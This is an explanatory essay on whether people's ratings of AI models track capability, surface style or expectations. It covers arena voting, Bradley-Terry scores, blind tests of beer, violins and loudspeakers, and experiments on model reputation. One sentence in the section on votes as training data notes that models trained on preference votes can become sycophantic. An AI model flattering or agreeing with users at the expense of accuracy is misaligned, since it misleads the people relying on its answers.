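# Do human judgments of AI model improvement track capability or surface style?

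## What a human rating of an AI model is made of

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few months. Users soon form a view on whether the new version is better than the old one. Those views influence reviews and buying decisions. Websites also collect these views as votes and use them to rank the models in public tables, and developers use the votes to help train the next models.

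Several things can make a new model seem smarter to someone who spends an afternoon with it. The model may solve problems that its predecessor got wrong, or it may give much the same answers in a warmer voice, with tidier headings. The person may also have read the launch announcement that morning and found the improvements it led them to expect. Often several of these causes act together.

Reactions to recent releases have concerned both capability and manner. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model he had used in the programming tool Claude Code that got things right by default. He knew which model he was using, but his impression rested on code that worked. In June 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. Mirchandani (2026), in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*, described it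 as more conversational and easier to talk to, which is largely a change of manner. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that November, its chief executive Sam Altman called the new models very smart but admitted that they still needed work on being "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most users' feedback on Astra was negative, despite strong benchmark results. One of the main complaints was that Astra misjudged what users wanted from it, which is a failure at the task as well as a problem of manner.

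Users of nearly every popular model have complained that it "got dumber". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, point out that such a complaint compares what a person received with what they expected. Users may therefore complain because their expectations have risen, even if the model's answers are no worse.

### Capability, style and expectation

*Capability* means how well a model does a task by a standard that doesn't depend on the rater's impression, for example whether the answer matches a known solution or the code runs. *Surface style* means the features of an answer that can change without changing its content, such as length, formatting, tone, emoji and confidence of wording.

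The *expectation effect* is the change in a rating caused by what the rater already believed about the model, including its brand, version and reputation. It resembles the placebo effect in medicine, where an inert pill has a real effect because the patient expects one. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which computer game players who expected an adaptive AI had a better experience, although the AI did not adapt. For language models, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes a study in which 162 people read a web page that matched, overstated or understated a model's capability, then worked with the model. People who read the overstated description rated the model more favourably than those who read the understated one, and part of the gap remained after they had used the model.

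In a *blind test* the raters do not know which product or model they are judging, and in a *sighted test* they do. A blind test is *double-blind* if the people running it do not know either, so they cannot hint at the answer. A rater in a blind test can sometimes still recognise a model from its habits of phrasing, and this is called *unblinding*.

Researchers can also give raters false labels. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models judged literary passages with no labels, with correct labels, and with labels that credited AI writing to a human. The passages stayed the same, so a difference between the conditions measures the label's effect on the judgments.

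### A single vote as a sum

A simple model puts these pieces together. A rater reads two answers, one from model A and one from model B, and picks the better one. Write *q* for the difference in quality that the rater can detect, *s* for the pull of the difference in style, and *e* for the pull of the difference in expectation. Each is positive when it favours A and negative when it favours B. The rest is noise: a hurried reading, a passing mood, a slip of the mouse. The rater picks A when *q* + *s* + *e* plus the noise comes out above zero. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, then

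$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(q + s + e), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-x)}.$$

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 1 gives 73% and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Sums of this kind are common in statistics. *DSArena* (2026) lists several established models that add the effects of extra features to a competitor's basic strength. Statisticians at Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, have also written a competitor's strength as a sum of parts inside σ.

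In this invented example comparing a new model with an old one, *s* = 0.4 because the new model writes more attractively, and *e* = 0.5 because it already has a good reputation. The table shows the new model's share of the votes when it is slightly better than the old one and when it is slightly worse.

| Detectable quality | Names shown | Names hidden | Names hidden, style equal |
|---|---|---|---|
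| New model slightly better (*q* = 0.3) | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| New model slightly worse (*q* = −0.3) | 65% | 52% | 43% |

When voters can see the models' names, the worse model wins comfortably. Someone who saw only the 77% figure could not work out *q*, because a large quality difference (*q* = 1.2) would give the same share if no other term contributed. To separate the terms, a researcher has to change one and see how the votes change.

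Hiding the models' names reduces *e* to zero unless raters work out which model is which. Style control adjusts for *s* by adding style features to the statistical model behind a ranking, but it covers only the features that have been measured. Answer keys and expert checking affect *q*, which includes only the difference in quality that a rater can detect. If two answers to a tax question differ in one figure and the rater cannot check that figure, *q* is close to zero even if the error is serious. An expert with the tax tables can bring *q* closer to the real difference.

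Adding the terms is a simplification, because *e* and *s* may each alter *q*. For example, a rater who expects little of a model (*e*) may look harder for its mistakes, and a clear layout (*s*) may make a mistake easier to find.

### How an anonymous arena collects votes

Many of the blind votes on language models come from public websites called arenas. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, within the research organisation LMSYS. It later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and draws new models for the next prompt.

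In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to score on the same scale. Visitors who cannot decide may keep chatting before they vote. The researchers filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. The site has another mode in which visitors pick two models by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes do not count toward the official ranking. An anonymous battle is close to a double-blind test because software picks the pair and nobody who knows the models' names is with the voter.

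Two further buttons let the visitor declare a tie or reject both answers. Unlike choosing between the answers, rejecting both requires a *judging standard*, the quality an answer must reach before the visitor calls it good. According to Chen and colleagues, a visitor presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short of that standard. The standard can shift over the months while the models stay fixed. It does not appear in *q* + *s* + *e*, which contains only differences between two answers.

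Individual votes are noisy. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes an arena run by the French government, acknowledges that some visitors may not read both answers carefully, or may judge by length, tone or formatting. Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and had graduate students judge them as experts, with the model names hidden. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and looked up the facts. The crowd's choice matched an expert's in 73% to 83% of cases. Two experts matched each other in 79% to 90%, so much of the disagreement arises even among careful raters, mostly over prompts with no single right answer.

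The same exercise suggests that checking increases *q*. Against the weaker model Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes, compared with 89% and 87% of the two experts' votes. On the scale of the sum, these shares are about 1.5 for the crowd and 2.1 and 1.9 for the experts. Some of the increase may come from lower noise rather than a larger *q*. We can't separate the two with this formula, because it fixes the amount of noise and expresses everything else in that unit.

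### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, is the usual way to give each AI model in a table a single score. It gives each competitor *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at σ(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*). The scores are the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Imagine three models, A, B and C, with 100 votes on each pair. A beats B in 64 votes, B beats C in 64, and A beats C in 76. The odds of A over B are 64 to 36, or 1.78 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.575. The odds of B over C are the same. Strengths of 0.575 for A, 0 for B and −0.575 for C therefore fit both pairs, and for A against C they predict σ(1.15), or 76%, which is the third result. Arenas publish such strengths on a scale that resembles chess ratings. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, give the conversion:

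$$\text{Rating}_i = 1000 + \frac{400\,\beta_i}{\ln 10}.$$

Model A gets a rating of 1100, B gets 1000 and C gets 900. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a 400-point lead to ten-to-one odds of winning. The ratings would have been the same if A and C had never been compared, which makes the method practical for hundreds of models.

Real votes fit less well. If A had beaten C in only 70 votes, the ratings would be 1083, 1000 and 917, and the predictions 62%, 62% and 72%. These predictions are slightly off for every pair but match each model's total number of wins. If A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, all by 64 to 36, every model would be rated 1000 and the three clear preferences would not show in the table. The plain rating model also does not account for ties, and Zilinskas and colleagues drop them.

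On 18 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 422 models and 9,191,536 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503. That 23-point gap means that Gemini should win only about 53 of every 100 votes between the two. Days later, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the weekly rankings, reported that the new Claude Fable 5.2 had entered at 1,503 points, level with the older Opus 4.6. Yet Mowshowitz noted the same week that Fable 5.2 at its highest setting led the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

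The models may have tied because everyday questions are too easy for the stronger one to do better, or because voters don't notice where it does. Differences in length or formatting are a less likely explanation, because *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena's default ranking has adjusted for them since May 2025. Tone could still matter. In an unadjusted blind ranking, the gap between two models reflects both *q* and *s*, averaged over the voters and their questions. 凤凰网 cautions that the votes measure subjective preference and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

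### Votes as training data

*Preference data* records which of two answers a person preferred, and developers use it to train models as well as rank them. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers. Developers usually start by training a *reward model*, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the standard form, set out in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(the first answer's reward − the second's), which is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to answers instead of models. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, so it can learn to produce whatever influenced the voters, including *s*.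 One possible result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

### Why style and bias are different things

Style (*s*) can be a legitimate reason for a vote, as *q* is, because a clear answer is more useful than a muddled one with the same content. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) cites research in which readers' comprehension changed with the reading level of a text even when its length did not, and it is sensible to vote for a plainer text that helps the reader understand more. It is fair to treat *e* as contamination, since a model's reputation does not improve the answer on the screen.

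Zilinskas and colleagues found a pattern that fits this view in about 137,000 votes from the French arena. A typical difference in the use of code blocks, which set program text apart in a box, went with 13% higher odds of winning on programming tasks and 6% lower odds on ordinary writing. This suggests that voters partly judge formatting by whether it is useful for the task, since a general taste for decoration would have favored code blocks in both. The evidence is thin because the researchers sorted the tasks with keyword rules that nobody had validated on these data.

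The measurements make surface style and capability even harder to separate. Length counts as style because a writer can pad an answer without adding anything, but a longer answer is often more complete, and a word count doesn't show whether the extra words are padding. Confident wording is also hard to classify. "Certainly" and "probably" differ in tone, but if the model is right more often when it writes "certainly", the word gives the reader useful information.

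Zilinskas and colleagues therefore leave two readings of their results open. Style control removes a bias if presentation sways people independently of content, but it removes part of better models' real advantage if those models also organise their answers better. They call for experiments that vary the presentation but keep the content fixed. Such experiments could show only that presentation changes votes. To call the effect a bias, a researcher would also need to find out whether readers of the better-presented answer understood more or got more done.

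## Blind and sighted tests of beer, loudspeakers and violins

Psychologists and market researchers measured expectation effects in ordinary products decades before people began rating chatbots. In the basic design, they compare blind and sighted ratings of the same product.

### Preferences that vanish without the label

In 1964 Ralph Allison and Kenneth Uhl sent five popular lagers to a few hundred volunteers (Money, 2014). *The Effects of Expectations on Perception* (Williams, 2007) reports that preferences for the same beer differed significantly depending on whether people drank it with or without a brand label. Without labels, drinkers generally seemed unable to taste a difference between the brands. Williams adds that the labels need not have changed how the beer tasted, since drinkers may have named the brand they thought the experimenter wanted to hear or the one they usually bought.

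A *triangle test* measures more directly whether people can tell two products apart. The taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and has to find the odd one out, so a guesser succeeds a third of the time. WARC, a marketing news service, reports such a test with 138 volunteers and three European lagers (Budvar, Heineken and Stella Artois). The results were close to guessing, though a small minority who can taste the difference could have gone unnoticed. If each volunteer had one attempt, guessing alone would produce about 46 correct answers, and it would take about 56 to make luck an unlikely explanation. If one drinker in ten could always tell the beers apart and the rest guessed, the expected number would be 55, just below that threshold.

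*Probably not the best lager in the world* describes a test in which people valued three beers twice, first blind and then with the bottles beside them. They could not identify their preferred lager when tasting blind, and their valuations changed once they saw the brands.

In 2004, Samuel McClure, Read Montague and colleagues ran the best-known cola experiment, giving 67 people unlabelled Coke and Pepsi inside a brain scanner. Scientific American's *buy this* reports that the drinks did about equally well and produced similar responses in a brain region associated with reward. The study's abstract, reproduced in Goldstein's *Your favorite taste or your favorite brand* (2005), describes the drinks as nearly identical in chemical composition. The researchers then repeated the test with the brands identified, and Williams lists the study among those in which brand information changed people's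 preferences.

Stanford Law School's *Neuro-Cola* (2008), a report of a talk by McClure, says that the blind tasters were evenly split between Coke and Pepsi. An even split is weaker evidence than a failed triangle test that tasters can't tell the two apart, because half the group might reliably prefer Coke and the other half Pepsi.

### Old violins in the dark

Violinists have long believed that instruments by Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù", two Italian makers of the 17th and 18th centuries, sound better than new ones. In *Preferences among old and new violins*, Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2012) tested this belief with 21 experienced players at a competition in Indianapolis. The three old violins were together worth about $10 million, roughly a hundred times as much as the three new ones. The players wore welders' goggles in a dim hotel room, and a dab of scent under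 each chinrest masked any smell that might identify a violin. The researcher who laid out the violins also wore goggles, so the test was double-blind.

After 20 minutes with all six instruments, 13 of the 21 players chose a new one to take home. With so few players, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing an old violin ran from 18% to 62%, too wide to show a general preference for new violins. But eight players chose the same new violin, while only one chose a particular Stradivari, which six volunteered as their least favourite. Asked whether their chosen violin was old or new, three players guessed correctly, seven guessed wrongly and seven had no idea. So the players had preferences without knowing which violins they were playing, but those preferences had little to do with age or price.

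Critics objected to testing violins in a hotel room. One violinist, quoted by National Geographic, said, "You don't test a Ferrari in a parking lot." The team's next study, *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014), gave ten renowned soloists two 75-minute sessions, one of them in a 300-seat concert hall. Six chose a new violin for an imaginary tour, and the soloists again did no better than chance at telling old violins from new. *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014) objects that the old-or-new guesses came from a 30-second guessing game. That objection is fair, but the soloists had much longer to form their preferences.

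Fritz and her colleagues then tested audiences instead of players. In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (2017), 55 listeners near Paris and 82 in New York compared three new violins with three Stradivaris, played behind a screen. Both audiences judged that the sound of the new violins carried better through the hall. The researchers asked only the New York audience which violins they preferred, and they preferred the new ones. In Paris, 39 listeners guessed the age of seven violins and got 122 of 273 guesses (45%) right.

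Even with larger audiences, the studies tested only a few instruments. The researchers acknowledge that three Stradivaris may not represent the rest. Curtin makes new violins for a living, though the blinding would have made it hard for that interest to influence the players. More importantly for the expectation effect, none of the three studies had a sighted condition. They show that blind preferences did not match the old violins' reputation, but they do not measure how much the same players' ratings would have changed had they seen the instruments.

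Critics also disagree about how blind listening should work. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* questions the live tests because memory of a sound fades and the researchers did not match loudness. It notes that Stradivaris have done better in blind tests with recordings, where listeners could switch freely between instruments. Stereophile's *blind double blind and not so blind* argues that rapid switching in audio tests stresses listeners and makes their answers random. Neither complaint is a general reason to distrust blind tests, since researchers can adjust how long listeners hear each sound while keeping the names hidden.

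### What sighted listeners stopped noticing

People who see a label can also miss a difference that they would notice without it. Olive (2009), in *The Dishonesty of Sighted Listening Tests*, recalls that when he joined the audio company Harman, some of its marketing, sales and engineering staff opposed blind tests because they believed that trained professionals were immune to bias. Toole and Olive (1994), in *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, tested that belief on 40 Harman employees, 25 of whom listened blind and 15 sighted.

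The employees rated four loudspeakers from 0 to 10 while listening to 30-second loops of four pieces of music. Two speakers, G and D, were large, expensive Harman models that differed only in the circuit dividing the signal between their drivers. S was a small, cheap plastic Harman system, and T was a competitor's prestige model. A cloth screen hid the speakers from the blind group, while the sighted group saw them and learned their brand, model and price before the music began. The researchers matched the speakers' loudness. They also moved the speakers between two rounds, which changed how they sounded.

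Moving the loudspeakers changed the blind listeners' ratings. They had no clear favourite in the first set of positions and strong preferences in the second. The sighted listeners' ratings hardly changed between positions. They consistently favoured G and D. They also rated T above S, which the blind listeners did not. Many of the sighted listeners admitted that, before listening, they had expected S to sound inferior.

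The two groups contained different people, so Toole and Olive also had four experienced listeners do both tests from the same seats. Their blind ratings of the speakers were close. Despite their experience, they rated G and D higher and S lower when they could see the speakers, and the choice of music almost stopped affecting their ratings. The sample is tiny and all four did the blind test first, but the pattern agrees with the larger experiment.

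Physical measurements also gave the blind ratings some support. Ratings of T varied by 2.3 points depending on where the listener sat, and a gap of 2 points counted as a strong preference. Measurements in an echo-free chamber then showed that T spread its sound unevenly in the range of the human voice, a real flaw that listeners had noticed without knowing anything about the speaker. Toole and Olive caution that all four speakers were good, and that some results might have differed if the gaps in quality had been larger.

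These results are hard to fit into the simple sum *q* + *s* + *e*. If a label only added a fixed amount to each rating, moving the speakers should have changed the sighted ratings as much as the blind ones. The sighted ratings barely changed, so *e* seems to have reduced the influence of *q*. But the sighted listeners may have heard the change and not reported it. Toole and Olive ask whether someone whose opinion of a brand was already on record would revise it when the same speaker sounded different.

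A peanut butter experiment described in Branding Strategy Insider's *Name Recognition Tops Taste Perception* found a similar effect. Blind tasters picked out the better product 60% of the time. When researchers put it in a jar with an unfamiliar label, only 20% of another group chose it, while 73% chose a worse one under a famous name. This is a marketing site's retelling, so the exact figures deserve less weight than those from the loudspeaker paper.

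### Before or after the first sip

A label might change what people experience, or only how they judge it afterwards. To distinguish these, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, varied when pub patrons learned what had been added to a beer. The patrons compared ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned before tasting, and a third learned after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

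The third group heard the news after the last sip, when it could no longer affect the tasting, so any difference between that group and the uninformed group must come from memory, second thoughts or a wish to give a sensible answer. People who heard the news first were subject to the same influences, but they may also have tasted the beer differently. If the news affected only the verdict, the two informed groups should have shifted about equally.

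Williams reports that about 60% of the uninformed group preferred the vinegar beer, although 80% of a separate sample expected vinegar to make beer worse. Preference for the vinegar beer fell significantly when people learned about the vinegar before tasting, but only slightly when they learned afterwards. Siegrist and Cousin (2009), in *Expectations influence sensory experience in a wine tasting*, found the same pattern with an Argentine red wine. According to Scientific American's *Grape Expectations*, they told some participants that a critic had given the wine 92 points, which was true, and others that it had received 72. The score changed ratings when people heard it before tasting but not after.

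Williams doubts that these designs can show *how* the experience changes. Someone who expects vinegar may swallow quickly and pay less attention to the flavour, with no change in the taste itself. All the groups also heard that one beer was MIT brew and the other a commercial brand such as Budweiser, which some patrons complained did not deserve to be called beer. The names could therefore have led those who did not yet know about the vinegar to expect the MIT brew to be better.

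His own experiment removed the names. At a free lemonade stand beside a cycle path, 75 people chose between regular lemonade and a slightly diluted version, both called "samples of lemonade". The diluted version was chosen by 50% of people who were not told about the dilution, 54% of those told before tasting and 60% of those told afterwards, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the beer result. With about 25 people in each group, only a difference of nearly 30 percentage points would have been significant, and "diluted" may have sounded pleasant to someone who had just been running on a hot day.

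### The brand as part of the pleasure

If a label changes the experience, it is less clear that the blind verdict is the right one. People who buy a Coke drink it from a labeled can, and violinists know who made the instrument they are playing. Fritz and colleagues cite a study in which a higher stated price made wine more pleasant to drink and increased activity in a brain area thought to register pleasure. When they asked a player in their own study where the new violin he had just chosen came from, he smiled and said, "I hope it's an [old] Italian."

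Alan Sircom, editor of the magazine Hi-Fi+, defended sighted tests on similar grounds in a reply to Olive, saying they can reflect the conditions in which people choose and use their equipment. Olive agreed that sighted tests are useful, because a company needs to know how design, price and brand affect buyers. A sighted test can predict whether a customer will be happy with a speaker at home, but Harman needed blind listening to find out whether its separate German version was worth making. Neither Germans nor other listeners reliably preferred one version to the other, and the company dropped the German version.

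### From tastes to answers

The timing of disclosure also matters in tests of AI models. The 162 people who read a web page about a language model read it before using the model, like the drinkers who knew about the vinegar in advance. The description could therefore have changed how they read the answers as well as how they scored them. This can easily happen with a long answer, because readers choose which parts to check. Expectations can also change how closely people check. Williams mentions an earlier study of shirts in which people who received information beforehand spent longer examining the goods. The loudspeaker results suggest that people who know which model they are using may also fail to report a real change in it.

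The defence of brands applies less well to AI models. Someone who enjoys a lager more because of its label has made no mistake, since they paid for the enjoyment, but a user who believes a wrong answer because it came from a famous model is still wrong. Some chatbot requests, such as a limerick for a birthday card, are close to matters of taste, but many have answers that someone can check.

This also limits what a blind test can settle. If blind voters split evenly between two programs meant to sort the same list, running the programs may show that only one works. There is no such answer key to show which of two lagers tastes better when tasters cannot tell them apart.

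## How a model's name and reputation change its ratings

Researchers can easily change an AI model's reputation without changing how it looks, which is hard to do with a loudspeaker. They can connect one model to two web pages with the same chat window, put a famous name on one page and a less famous name on the other, and see whether people rate the model differently.

In these experiments, all participants know they are using an AI, and only the model's supposed standing changes. Other experiments label the same text as the work of a person or an AI. The two designs are easy to confuse, but their labels can have opposite effects. Someone may trust a doctor more than any chatbot and still expect more from this year's chatbot than from last year's.

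### One model, three descriptions

The experiment with 162 people who read a web page before using a model included three GPT models and three Claude models. The researchers used public benchmark rankings to sort each family into a top, middle and bottom tier. They crossed the tier each person used with the tier the page advertised, which gave nine combinations per family, with nine people in each. Equal numbers of people used models that the page described accurately, oversold or undersold.

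Everyone did the same three tasks in the same order. They generated an image to match a target picture, wrote a message to persuade a furniture dealer to hire them, and turned strings of letters such as BLMPF into funny phrases. They could earn a $10 bonus on each task. Before and after the session, they answered questions about how useful and easy to use the model was and how intelligent and competent it seemed.

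| Description on the page | Useful and easy to use (1–5), before use | Intelligent and competent (1–7), before use |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a random person from the oversold group gives a higher intelligence rating than a random person from the undersold group about 68% of the time, and a higher usefulness rating about 62% of the time.

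Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from underselling. An undersold page lowered ratings well below those for an accurate page, while an oversold page did not raise them significantly. Perhaps people already expect a lot from any well-known chatbot, so praise can add little. The usefulness result is less certain because its p-value was 0.029 and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

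The page combined a model's name with a description, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also compared tiers within each family, so it can't show whether OpenAI's name leads to higher or lower ratings than Anthropic's. The effect did not vary detectably with how often participants used chatbots or how comfortable they were with AI, but the researchers did not ask what participants already thought of the particular models.

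### How ratings moved with use

As people used the models, those whose page had undersold the model raised their ratings and those whose page had oversold it lowered theirs, which narrowed the gap between the groups. People who had read an accurate page also lowered their ratings slightly, so even an accurate description seems to have raised expectations a little above what the models delivered. Ratings changed more when the mismatch between page and model was larger.

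This must partly reflect people learning what the model was really like, but the design complicates the comparison. Nobody with a top-tier model could be in the oversold group, and nobody with a bottom-tier model could be in the undersold group, so oversold people had weaker models on average. Their ratings may have fallen because they started high, because the model was poorer, or both.

The researchers addressed this by holding the real tier constant, and the correction still grew with the mismatch. Because only the page varied in that comparison, the result shows that the page's influence faded with use, but not how well the final ratings ranked better models above worse ones, which a buyer reading reviews would want to know.

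The page also affected how people worked, mainly on the letter task. The oversold group sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together. The researchers suggest that these people kept asking for something the model was failing to give them. The undersold group wrote longer messages and treated the model more like a partner. Because a model's answers depend on the prompt, expectations can change the answers people get as well as how they judge them. The letter task was both the most open-ended and the last, so either could explain why the difference was largest there.

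### The quality of the work

GPT-5 scored the finished work from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria for each task. A step up in the real tier raised the overall score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). A step up in the description, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.276).

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the description, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations per step. It includes zero, but also an effect nearly as large as that of a step in the real tier, so the researchers' conclusion that quality depended only on the model's capability is a little too strong. The interval is wide partly because people who were told their model was better than it was tended to have weaker models, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

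Still, a large effect would be surprising, at least for the job message. Participants mostly submitted what the model had written, so a low opinion of the model couldn't make their work much worse. On a scale where 1 means identical text, their messages scored around 0.9 for similarity to the closest message from the model.

GPT-5 rated the better models' job messages as better and their letter phrases as funnier. Image scores did not differ significantly between model tiers, so someone who judged the models on images alone would have had little difference to notice.

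### Did impressions ignore performance?

The quality of a person's work had almost no correlation with the change in their usefulness rating (−0.01) and only a weak one with the change in their intelligence rating (0.11), and neither correlation was statistically significant. But both rating changes correlated with whether the model had met the person's expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and with how much their confidence in doing the tasks with the chatbot had risen (0.47 and 0.36). The researchers infer that user ratings measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself".

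GPT-5's quality scores are the first of several reasons to doubt that conclusion. Three people rated 54 submissions from each task without knowing which model or page each came from. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.30 with the average of their ratings, the same as the correlation between pairs of human raters. GPT-5 was therefore about as good a judge as one more person, but one person can't reliably judge whether a phrase is funny.

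Noise of this kind hides real relationships. After a standard correction for noise in the three-rater average, GPT-5's estimated correlation with a very large panel is about 0.4. If the true correlation between impressions and quality were 0.3, scores this noisy would reduce the measured correlation to about 0.12, close to the 0.11 the study found for intelligence. This calculation may overstate the effect of noise, since averaging over three tasks should have made the scores more reliable. GPT-5's scores also reflected the difference between tiers, so they were not pure noise, but the study still can't distinguish a modest link between impressions and quality from no link.

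GPT-5's scores were also weakest on the two tasks where they were most needed, because the models' tiers clearly differed there. Its agreement with the human raters was only 0.17 on the job messages and 0.16 on the letter phrases. It agreed fairly well with them on images (0.58), where everyone could compare the result with the target.

The choice to predict change also affects the result, because a change in rating depends on the judge's starting point as well as on quality. Someone who expects poor work and gets passable work has more reason to revise their rating than someone who expects excellent work and gets it. Even a perfect judge of quality would therefore show a weaker link between quality and change than between quality and the final rating.

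The predictors that did work have a different weakness, because they measure almost the same thing as the outcome. A person who says the model exceeded expectations has nearly said that their opinion of it went up. The researchers reply that the two questions came at different times and used different scales. That's true, but the same person answered both in one sitting, and an enjoyable session could raise both. The confidence questions were also partly about the chatbot. Participants who agreed with the item "I believe I succeeded at the image generation task using the chatbot" were partly crediting the chatbot.

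Confidence also had a weak correlation of 0.21 with the quality of the work (p = 0.008), so people had some sense of how well they had done. Whether the model met expectations on the letter task predicted the overall change much better than whether it met expectations on the job message. People did the letter task just before the final questions, so this result may partly reflect a fresh memory.

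### From a web page to a leaderboard

The researchers extend their finding to the votes behind public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. It doesn't fit those votes well, because the study's participants read a name and a description before they began, whereas Chatbot Arena voters don't see the models' names before they vote.

The judgments also differ in form. Each participant used and rated only one model, so the rating had to depend on what the participant thought a chatbot should be able to do. An arena visitor compares two answers, and one with very high expectations will be disappointed by both but can still say which is better.

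The experiment is a better guide to ratings that people give when they can see the model's name, such as product reviews, posts in the week of a launch, and surveys of employees whose company has just announced a new AI tool. People who were oversold the model ended with somewhat higher ratings, but also with the largest drop from where they began. This suggests that a company that looks only at star ratings could consider its campaign a success while users were telling each other that the model was disappointing.

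### Three stars or five

A tier label can matter even when the model's name isn't well known. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* reports an experiment in which 365 people in the United Kingdom chose between two versions of a fictional model called GREGALE. Both were really GPT-4o mini, but one was labelled with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some people also saw energy grades modelled on the European label for household appliances, with an F for the five-star version and a B for the three-star version.

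Only 4.7% of people picked the three-star version when they saw stars alone, compared with 39.3% of those who also saw the energy grades. Among those who saw the grades, the 105 people who picked five stars reported a median satisfaction of 6.0, against 5.3 for the 68 who picked three. The five-star group also rated the quality of the answers higher. A random five-star user was more satisfied than a random three-star user about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. The two groups wrote similar numbers of prompts of similar length, although the study had little power to detect a difference in either.

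This comparison is weak because people chose their own version. Someone willing to give up two stars to save electricity may be more critical of AI in general, and might have given GPT-4o mini a lower rating whatever the label. Only the display of energy grades was randomized. One could compare the average satisfaction of everyone who saw the grades with that of everyone who didn't, since the share using the three-star version was about 35 percentage points higher in the first group. But the expected difference would be only about a third of the label's effect on one person, which is hard to detect with 365 people. The grades might also affect satisfaction directly, for example by making people feel guilty about choosing an F.

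### Partial correction

In two experiments with 1,260 participants in total, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026, *From Expectation to Evaluation*) used short statements to raise or lower people's expectations, then asked them to judge suggestions. People rated suggestions of equivalent quality more highly when their expectations were higher, and the distortion grew with the gap between what they expected and what they got.

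This result and the web-page experiment, where bigger mismatches led to bigger corrections, can both be true if people correct only part of the way. For example, if a model deserves 5 out of 7, one user might expect 6 and another 7. If each moves halfway towards 5 after trying it, the first ends at 5.5 and the second at 6. The second user makes the larger correction, a full point instead of half a point, but still overrates the model by more.

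If ratings behave like this, more experience with a model should keep shrinking the error. The web-page experiment lasted one session, so it can't show how quickly the error shrinks or whether some of the first impression is permanent. Sun and colleagues report that people tended to make these adjustments without being aware of them. If raters don't know they are using a model's reputation, asking them to ignore it is unlikely to help, which is a reason to hide the name.

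### An ordinary mouse with "AI support"

Raised expectations don't always raise later ratings. The clearest example comes from research on *AI washing*, marketing that exaggerates how much AI a product contains. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which was described in three ways: as an ordinary mouse, as one with software that predicted and smoothed its movements, and as one that adjusted to the student's heart rate and sweat through a sensor under their left hand.

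The researchers staged a small connection error and showed made-up readings on a screen to make the deception convincing. No student suspected a trick, even when asked about deception at the end.

They chose the task because psychologists know how to measure it. Fitts' law, from 1954, relates the time a person needs to hit a target to the target's distance *D* and width *W*. The difficulty of a movement, in bits, is

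$$ID = \log_2\!\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right).$$

A target 1 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of 5 bits, so someone who reaches it in 0.9 seconds scores about 5.6 bits per second. Because the score rises with speed, the researchers also adjusted for how widely each student's clicks scattered, so that a student could not score well by being fast and careless.

| Measure | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
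|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance, before use (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Perceived workload, after use (0–100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Perceived usability, after use (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Speed and accuracy (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

The students' expectations rose by about two points out of seven, and nothing else changed significantly. If anything, they found the biosensor mouse less usable, perhaps because they had to keep one hand on a sensor that did nothing.

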